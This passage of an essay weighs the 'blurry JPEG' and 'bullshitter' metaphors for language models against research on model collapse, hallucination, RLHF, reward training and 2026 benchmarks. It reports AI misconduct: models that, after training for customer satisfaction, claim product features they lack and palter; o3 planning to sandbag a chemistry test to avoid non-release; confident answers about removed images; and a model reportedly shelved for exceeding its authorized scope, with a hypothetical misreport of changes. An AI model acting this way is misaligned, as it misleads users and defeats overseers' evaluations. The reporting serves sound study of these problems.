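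Chiang describes a passage that ChatGPT wrote about losing a sock in the dryer, in the style of the Declaration of Independence, as interpolation between two points in "lexical space", and this is a fair account of the passage. If a defender of the metaphor extended the term to everything described above, even a translation that follows newly invented rules, it would be hard to think of an answer that didn't count as interpolation, and the term would no longer help to predict where a model will fail.

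The metaphor fits best when a chatbot answers a factual question from its parameters alone, and less well when the relevant text is in the prompt. Chiang ended by asking what use a blurry JPEG is to people who still have the original. Many chatbots now search the web and work from the pages they find, so they use the original too, although they can still misreport it.

### Copies of copies

A JPEG loses more detail each time it is resaved. By the same reasoning, Chiang predicted that OpenAI would try to keep model-generated text out of GPT-4's training data. He also proposed judging a model's output by whether companies came to use it to train new models. If they did, we should have more confidence in it, and once the output was as good as the input, the comparison with lossy compression would no longer apply.

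Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tried the equivalent of resaving a JPEG in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for several generations. The models got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

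This happens partly because rare facts disappear. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions some fact, and each generation of model trains on 1,000 documents sampled from the previous one. Even if the previous model has learned the frequencies perfectly, the chance that no document in the sample mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, later generations cannot learn it. Common facts survive much longer, so the text becomes more uniform before it becomes nonsense.

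This experiment replaced the human text with generated text, and the result depends heavily on that. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the models declined much less. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, linear regression, the error after n generations of replacement is n times the error after one. If each generation's data joins everything that came before, the factor is at most

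1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are. Their experiments with small language models trained on children's stories had the same pattern. The web is closer to the second case, since old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear, but the proof assumes a steady supply of data and does not cover a web in which people write less and less of the new text.

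Companies now deliberately train models on generated text, which by Chiang's test counts partly against his metaphor. Microsoft trained Phi-4, the control model in the book experiment, largely on text generated by other models, chiefly GPT-4o. In Microsoft's own tests, Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. This doesn't fit the metaphor, because a resaved JPEG is never sharper than the file it came from.

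Microsoft's developers, however, started with human-written material, had models revise their own drafts, and filtered the results, rather than simply feeding one model's output to the next. This matters because of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that a copy made only from an earlier copy can't contain more information about the original than the earlier copy did. A developer who runs generated code and keeps only the programs that pass tests adds information that did not come from the earlier copy. Without such a check, or a supply of human text, the comparison with a resaved JPEG still holds.

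## Bullshitter: indifference to truth

Lossy compression explains why a chatbot may lack the date on which a city was founded, but not why it gives a date anyway instead of saying that it doesn't know. The bullshitter metaphor suggests that what a model tells people doesn't depend on what is true, and that the model will sound equally confident when it lacks the relevant information. Some models behave much like this, others much less so, and training can strengthen or weaken this tendency in the same model.

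### Liars and bullshitters

*On Bullshit* (Frankfurt 1988, first published in 1986) discusses an anecdote about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. His friend Fania Pascal was ill and told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted because she didn't know how such a dog feels. Pascal wasn't lying, since she did feel bad. Frankfurt thinks Wittgenstein's complaint, if he had one, was that she described her feeling without trying to get it right.

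A liar has to pay attention to the truth, because he must think he knows it and must fit his falsehood to the surrounding facts. A used-car dealer who knows that a car has been in an accident and lies about it will also hide the repair bill. A bullshitting dealer says the car had one careful owner because that helps to sell cars, though he has never looked into its history. Like any bullshitter, he conceals the fact that he doesn't care whether his statements are true. His claim may even be true, since Frankfurt insists that bullshit need not be false. He compares it to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy and is objectionable only because of how someone made it.

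Frankfurt's bullshitter is therefore indifferent to the truth but pretends to care about it. Frankfurt also expects bullshit whenever people have to talk about something they know too little about, as politicians often do. This observation concerns the speaker's situation rather than his character, and it applies to language models better than the rest of the account does.

### The argument that ChatGPT is bullshit

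In 2024, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT is a bullshitter. They begin with its designers' goal of producing statistically likely text that reads as if a person wrote it. True sentences are often likely, so ChatGPT will be right more often than chance, but in the philosophers' view it still aims at convincing text rather than truth.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" defines bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. It calls bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about their aims, as a car dealer does when pretending to know a car, and "soft" if the speaker has no such intention.

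Hicks, Humphries and Slater's main argument is that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has a mind. If it has no intentions, it has no intention to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, these reflect its design, which aims at sounding human, so it is still indifferent. One objection is that a rock has no intention to convey truths either, and nobody calls it a bullshitter. They reply that a rock doesn't produce sentences that look like assertions and wasn't designed to convince people.

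They are less sure about hard bullshit. Developers kept adjusting ChatGPT until its text resembled human conversation, and this kind of selection can give something a function, much as evolution gave the heart the function of pumping blood. If such a function counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass for a speaker with beliefs, and so to deceive people about what it is doing. They admit that this argument depends on controversial views about minds.

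The same paper argues against the word "hallucination". A person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there, but ChatGPT doesn't perceive anything. The same process produces its true and false statements, so a falsehood doesn't mean that the process has gone wrong. Hicks, Humphries and Slater fear that the word encourages people to repair the model's inputs, as if the problem were misperception, and that it lets companies blame the model for faults in their product. In their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when what it says is true.

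"ChatGPT is bullshit" is right that "hallucination" suggests a malfunction where there may be none. Its premise that ChatGPT is designed to imitate human writing is weaker. That describes pretraining well, but developers also reward chatbots for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, and true answers often do better on both counts. A chatbot's intentions, if it has any, could come from this training as well as from imitating text.

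Web search can make a chatbot much more accurate, contrary to the claim in "ChatGPT is bullshit" that connecting one to a search engine or database doesn't work very well. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o correctly answered 38% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without searching the web, while a version that searched got 90% right. Calling everything ChatGPT writes bullshit, including the true statements, also doesn't help a user decide which statements to check.

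### Can a program be indifferent?

Indifference is normally an attitude, which only an agent can have. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* therefore objects that the thesis applies Frankfurt's concept to something that isn't an agent. In Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, an academic argues that the thesis misunderstands both the philosophy and the technology, and points out that Frankfurt's project was moral. It isn't obvious that a program can be the target of moral criticism.

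Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all mental metaphors for chatbots. They argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because it is wrong to compare them with the human mind. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) also criticize the bullshit thesis, and prefer judging the quality of the output to guessing at the state of the system that produced it.

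Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply to the objection about attitudes that indifference can be a mere absence of concern. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, accepts this for the sake of argument but objects that a bullshitter has to say something, and that saying something normally requires an intention. Wind in the trees, for example, can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet.

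Fisher solves this with a definition that doesn't mention minds. "Mindless bullshitting" is responding to a request for facts with a statement the system hasn't assessed for truth or falsity. A poem written on request doesn't count, because nobody asked for facts. By this definition, language models can bullshit but don't have to. A chatbot isn't bullshitting if it compares a draft with reference texts before the user sees it, or if it passes a question about the distance between two cities to a program that calculates the answer. Even a poor check is enough. A model that relies on a bad encyclopedia is mistaken, as a person would be, but it isn't bullshitting. Fisher also imagines a model that checks its statements and releases only the false ones, which would make it more like a liar.

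In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time that John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond, though she knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 from which Major emerged soaked and smiling. In November, it answered the same question by saying there was no record of the incident. Fisher at first thought ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but she concedes in a footnote that other users were still getting false stories. Chatbots also sample their replies at random, so one changed reply would be weak evidence of checking.

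Another answer to the objection is that the intentions belong to the company. Gorrieri (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, says that bullshit disregards the truth, doesn't admit this, and serves an ulterior motive. For ChatGPT, she says the motive is OpenAI's wish to keep people using the product. This avoids the question of whether a program can be indifferent to truth, because the people who run OpenAI can have motives. Her claim that ChatGPT doesn't admit its disregard for truth is more debatable, since the website carries a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, although warning about mistakes is not the same as admitting indifference.

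Fisher's definition is the most useful of these proposals because people can find out whether a system runs a check. But she assumes that a model generating text in the ordinary way does not assess whether the text is true. She qualifies this with "as far as we know", and evidence could overturn it because it is a claim about what happens inside the network.

### Measuring indifference

In Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, indifference becomes a number. For each of many statements, the researchers record the model's "belief" p, the probability it gives to the statement being true. They also record whether the model tells the user that the statement is true. Their Bullshit Index is

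BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model affirms, μ₀ is the average belief in those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it affirms. The quantity r is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one variable can only be yes or no.

Suppose a shopping assistant's beliefs in four statements about a phone are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, so their standard deviation σ is about 0.35. The assistant's index depends on which statements it affirms to the customer.

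| Statements affirmed | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| All four | undefined | undefined |

The honest assistant and the systematic liar both score close to 0, as they should under Frankfurt's distinction, because what they say depends on what they believe. The assistant that affirms one likely and one unlikely statement scores 1.

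The last two rows reveal a weakness in the index, which mixes indifference to truth with eagerness to affirm. The assistant that affirms three statements has become readier to say yes, and its index rises even though it still affirms only the statements it believes most. An assistant that says yes to everything resembles the bullshitting dealer, yet it has no index because there are no values to average for μ₀.

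Liang and colleagues used the index in a simulated shop called Marketplace. The assistant can see a table of product features, while the customer sees only the prices. In 1,200 scenarios, each in three versions, the customer asks about a feature that the cheapest product has, lacks, or may or may not have because the table doesn't specify it. The researchers compared two small Meta models before and after RLHF that rewarded them for immediate customer satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, this is how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature:

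| What the table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, more than a quarter of its range. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. That is a fair reading, but the indifference is not complete. After RLHF, Llama-3-8b still claimed the feature 30 percentage points less often when the product lacked it than when the product had it. Some of the rise in the index may reflect the models' learned habit of saying yes.

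The measure of belief also needs care. The researchers ask the model a separate multiple-choice question about the statement and use the probability of the first token of its response. This method has some support from a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that large models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions, so that answers they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. But Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the first-token probabilities of models trained to follow instructions often pointed to a different option from the written reply, with mismatches in over 60% of cases for some models.

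A first-token probability is also only the same network's answer to a differently worded question, so the index is safest to read as a measure of consistency between a model's statements to a customer and its answers to direct questions. That consistency matters even if the model has no beliefs, because a customer is badly served by an assistant that picks "not specified" on a test and then promises the feature in conversation.

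The index is least convincing in the paper's appendix, where GPT-4o-mini scores 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987. These figures come only from scenarios that contained bad news about a product. A perfectly honest model would have a low belief in the good news and would deny it nearly every time, so there would be too little variation for the correlation to mean much. The printed correlations also don't match the formula. The one for GPT-4o-mini is −0.48, which would give an index of 0.52. The figures would agree if the decimal point is misplaced and the true correlation is −0.048.

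### Four kinds of bullshit

Liang and colleagues also used the model o3-mini to look for four kinds of misleading language in the replies. Besides Marketplace, they used prompts about politics and conspiracy theories, and a new test, BullshitEval. It has 2,400 scenarios, made from 100 assistant roles, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser, with four versions of the background information and six questions for each. The table gives the increases after RLHF, in percent as the paper reports them.

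| Kind | Example | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | A red car combines "style, charm, and adventure" | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words | Studies suggest a product may help in some cases | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Paltering | Praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | Drones greatly reduce delivery times, with no evidence given | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

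Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, also did more harm after RLHF. The researchers estimated how much each kind of language reduced the value customers got from their purchases. The loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims stayed roughly the same. Checking individual facts would not protect a customer from paltering, because each statement is true.

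Asking models to reason before answering did not make them more candid. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o-mini used 20.9% more empty rhetoric and 11.5% more paltering. Most models used fewer weasel words, and unverified claims rose by 16.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell for two other models. The index for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did not change significantly. Giving the assistant a conflict of interest, by prompting it to serve both the user and a company, had a worse effect. All four kinds of bullshit became more common, and unverified claims rose by about 26% for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

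People find it hard to agree on what counts as bullshit. In the paper's studies with human raters, agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The o3-mini judge matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases, but the majority is a weak standard when raters barely agree. Many prompts also tell the model to sell something. In one example, GPT-4o-mini's sales pitch for a used car praises its eye-catching colour but also discloses its engine misfires and minor accidents.

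Weasel words are a particularly problematic category because a phrase like "This may help in some cases" is evasive if the evidence is clear but appropriate if the evidence is mixed. Training a model to avoid all such phrases would make it sound more certain than it should. To tell an evasive hedge from an honest one, we need to know how likely the model is to be right.

### Why models guess

Developers test language models in conditions much like those Frankfurt described, where people have to talk without knowing enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, three of them at OpenAI, analyses this similarity. They explain separately why a base model makes factual errors and why post-training doesn't remove them.

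Their explanation of the first problem compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them plausible errors. A model that could write only valid statements could also be used to sort the pile, so writing is at least as hard as sorting. In the paper's approximate form, leaving out some correction terms:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

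Language models make few grammatical errors because grammar follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of them. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate the share not yet seen. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

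None of this forces a chatbot to give a date, since it could say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of benchmarks for teaching models not to. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a wrong answer costs k points, a model that has a probability c of being right can expect

c − k(1 − c)

points from answering, and 0 from declining. Say the model is 60% confident. When errors cost nothing, answering gains 0.6 points on average. When an error costs 3 points, answering gains 0.6 − 3 × 0.4, which is a loss of 0.6. The model should answer only if c is greater than k/(1 + k). That threshold is 0 when errors are free, so even a wild guess is worth making, and it is 75% when an error costs 3 points. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty in their instructions, so that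 a model can adjust.

OpenAI published an example with the paper. On SimpleQA, the older model o4-mini looks slightly better by accuracy alone:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions if errors are free | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | −51 | −4 |

The SimpleQA questions are deliberately difficult, so users would see different error rates in ordinary conversations. But the comparison shows that a developer can cut errors by two thirds while losing almost no correct answers. Both models generate text by next-token prediction, so prediction alone can't be why o4-mini guesses so much more.

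Models from different companies also differ in this way. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the testing firm Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, has 6,000 factual questions and deducts a point for each wrong answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53% of them correctly, but when it did not, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus answered only about 36% correctly, but gave wrong answers to only about half of the rest. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro resembled the bullshitter more than Claude did, although it was also right more often. Both companies have since released newer models, so these figures show how much models can differ, not how current ones compare.

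A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question and picks the most probable option is not quite bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, because she is using everything she knows about the truth. Presenting a guess in the same tone as a known fact does resemble bullshit, because the reader can't tell the two apart. A chatbot that wrote "probably 1912, but I'm not sure" would still be guessing, but the reader would know it. To do this reliably, the chatbot would need some information about how likely it is to be right.

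### What a model can detect about its own knowledge

Several studies have found such information. Kadavath and colleagues had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct. Large models did this fairly well, and better when they first saw several of their own attempts. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This worked, but the predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of questions.

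OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) suggests that post-training can make this information harder to read from the output. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy was under 1 percentage point after pretraining and about 7 points after post-training. This agrees with the direction of the Marketplace results. Pretraining penalizes confident errors heavily, while people who rate replies may reward confidence.

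In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using only a language model's internal activity. It was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that classifiers of this kind could fail on simple negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A classifier may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as how familiar a statement is.

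Using the tracing method described in the section on autocomplete, Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether it answers a question. By default, a group of features pushes Haiku toward saying that it can't answer. When a question names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default and Haiku answers. The researchers made up the name "Michael Batkin" and asked which sport he plays. The default stayed on and Haiku declined to answer. When they artificially activated the known-entity features, Haiku invented a sport for him.

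The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognised his name, and that this suppressed the default even though Haiku didn't know a paper he had written.

This is evidence against the assumption that ordinary text generation involves no check. Haiku's readiness to answer depends partly on whether it has information about the subject, so it is not entirely indifferent. But the check concerns how familiar a name is, not whether the answer is true. By Fisher's definition, Haiku was still bullshitting about Karpathy, because nothing assessed the statement it made. The finding also supports a more specific warning than the metaphor does, that we should expect invented answers most often when a question asks for an obscure detail about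 a well-known person or subject.

### Deception and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies now publish tests for deception by their models, and some of what they call deception closely resembles bullshitting. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test in which researchers removed the images from questions about scientific charts. The earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. These answers couldn't depend on what the charts showed, but they gave the impression that the model was reporting what it saw, much as Frankfurt's bullshitter gives the impression of trying to tell the truth.

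Other cases look more like lying. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, described an experiment in which o3 read in a document that models which did too well on a chemistry test would not be released. In its chain of thought, o3 planned to get some answers wrong so that it would score below 50%. A bullshitter could not carry out this plan, because a model needs to know which answers are correct to choose which ones to spoil and to keep its score just under the limit.

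A chain of thought isn't always a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, so researchers should also compare scores with and without the document. If a model gets the same questions right when nothing depends on its score, it was able to answer them. This comparison is a practical way to apply Frankfurt's distinction because nobody has to decide whether the model has a mind. A liar's false statements change when the facts or the incentives to hide them change, while a bullshitter's statements change only with what will please or persuade the audience.

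The most prominent recent case does not fit either description easily. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, to the public in October 2026. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

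Exceeding one's authority is an act rather than a statement, so by itself it is neither a lie nor bullshit. Suppose a company tells a model to repair one database and the model also changes a second. It may then report truthfully that it changed both. If it reports that it changed only the first, it may have lied, using its record of the changes to decide what to leave out. Or it may have bullshitted, writing the kind of summary that usually comes at the end of a repair without using the record. Testers could tell these apart by altering the record. A bullshitter's summary would stay much the same, whereas a liar would leave out whatever the new record showed it had done wrong.

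OpenAI would have had a reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra whichever of these was true, and even if all the model's reports had been accurate. The bullshitter metaphor implies that users should check what a chatbot says before relying on it. That is good advice for a question about John Major and a pond, but it would not stop a model from changing the wrong database. The company has to limit what the model can do to prevent that.

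## Reward training, tools and long tasks: what the images leave out

A language model can change the wrong database only if another program carries out what it writes, and none of the four images includes such a program. They describe a model that learned from text and answers a question once, which fits the ChatGPT of 2022 fairly well. Developers have since trained models on problems with checkable answers and connected them to tools, and the most striking results of 2026 come from systems that combine this training with tools.

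### Rewarding answers that pass a check

In RLHF, the reward depends on what people like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces their judgment with a program that checks the answer. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this has become the dominant way to post-train reasoning models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples.

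The method is a loop, which *ReSyn* (2026) sets out step by step. Suppose the problem is "How many whole numbers divide 360 exactly?" and the developer has stored the correct answer, 24. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because the software samples each token. In two, it factors 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 to get 24. In the other six, it lists divisors one by one and misses some. A program ignores the working, compares each final answer with 24, and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0.

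A common version of the method then compares each reward with the others in its group, using a formula that also appears in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. An automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. The process then repeats with another problem.

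One update changes little. In a toy version, a single number controls the share p of attempts that use factoring, and each update adds 0.1 × √(p(1 − p)) to the log-odds of p (ln(p/(1 − p))). The first update raises p from 25% to 25.8%, and it takes about 76 updates to reach 90%. Factoring becomes more common because it passes the check more often, without anyone telling the model that it is the better method.

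Pretraining raises the probability of text that somebody actually wrote. Reward training raises the chance that the model's own attempt will pass:

Σ P(attempt | problem) × reward(attempt)

Suppose 70 of 100 web pages say that 360 has 22 divisors, and the other 30 give the correct answer, 24. A base model that predicts these pages well gives 22 a probability of 0.7. Training that rewards correct answers pushes that probability toward zero, however common the mistake is on the web. A correct solution earns the same reward whether it is new or comes from a textbook.

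For problems whose answers a program can check, the training objective does include truth, contrary to the bullshitter image. The JPEG image doesn't fit either, because there is no original for the solution to resemble. But the program checks only the answer, so a lucky guess of 24 earns the full reward, and no program can mark a eulogy this way. Reward training also starts from a pretrained model, so the likelihood of a wording can still influence what the model tries, as o1's errors on ciphers suggest.

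### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after it using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

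pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a model's score on a benchmark is the average over all the problems. Imagine a benchmark with two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reward training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
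| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models did better with many. The base models could also already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what reward training can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

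One reason to expect such a limit is that, with this method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the group mean.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accepts that there are studies on both sides but argues that reward training does create new abilities, by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, too rarely for any realistic test to detect. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 95%, the model will solve the hard one 60% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

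Pass@k also has a weakness when k is large. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once in 1,000 attempts. A correct final answer among hundreds of attempts is therefore weak evidence that the model can solve the problem. This is less of a concern in programming, where a random guess rarely passes a set of tests.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A solution that turns up once in 170,000 attempts is in the base model's distribution, but users would almost never see it. If Yue and colleagues are right, critics of language models gain little, because next-token prediction would then have taught base models more than the word "autocomplete" suggests. If Yue and colleagues are wrong, some of the models' abilities come from reward training, which the images leave out.

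### The agent loop

An agent is a model running in a loop, where its output triggers actions and the results become part of its next input. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test. The model writes a command to open a file. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model writes a correction, the harness applies it and reruns the test, and any error message goes into the next input. The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

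When a model uses tools, some of the text it reads comes from outside the model. If it runs a program that fails, the error message depends on what the program did, regardless of what programmers usually write at that point. The photocopier in Ted Chiang's essay could not detect that it had changed the room sizes on a floor plan. An agent can often find its own mistakes by running a test, though it may misread the result or test the wrong thing.

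Small differences in reliability also matter more on long tasks. If each of 50 steps succeeds 98% of the time and any failure ruins the task, the agent finishes 36% of its tasks. If it notices and repairs half of its failures, the success rate per step rises to 99%, and it finishes 61%. So even if reward training only makes a model more reliable, as Yue and colleagues believe, the trained model may complete long tasks that its base model almost never could.

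### Benchmark scores in 2026

FrontierMath is the research group Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the latter score as 98%.

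The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first had 50 problems and the second had 43, after Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of FrontierMath's problems. The corrections can't explain much of the increase, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible, a score of 5% would mean solving only about 9% of the rest.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something closer to an agent's work. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so players have to work out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

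Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared this figure with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. A single score doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model rather than the software around it.

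With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness and 35.2% with the standard one. Memory between steps made a large difference, and the image of a model that answers once leaves it out. ARC Prize also found that, with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra kept track of objects and rules in notes written in its own shorthand. These results are hard to reconcile with a system that only repeats familiar text, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

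### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

A developer can train a model for a known type of test but can't give it the answer to an unsolved problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of mathematical results from an unreleased model (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. The model may have solved others that OpenAI considered too minor to publish.

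The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one argument that two of the papers depended on, and it revised 14 others (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, only one of which had a formally verified proof.

Formal verification here means that a person or a model has written the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such proofs by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or repairable but worries about the unverified majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model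 failed to solve.

Lean checks whether a proof follows from its assumptions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result is interesting. Some of the papers may also be of little use to other mathematicians. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

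The verified proofs can't have passed on plausible wording alone, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that language models can produce only the appearance of correct reasoning. The bullshitter image is still a useful warning about the other 58%, because a wrong proof from the same model may look as convincing as a right one.

A larger claim followed in November, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. His secondhand report is not enough to treat the problem as solved, but if other mathematicians confirm the proof and its formal statement, the result will matter more than any benchmark score.

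### Time horizons and their limits

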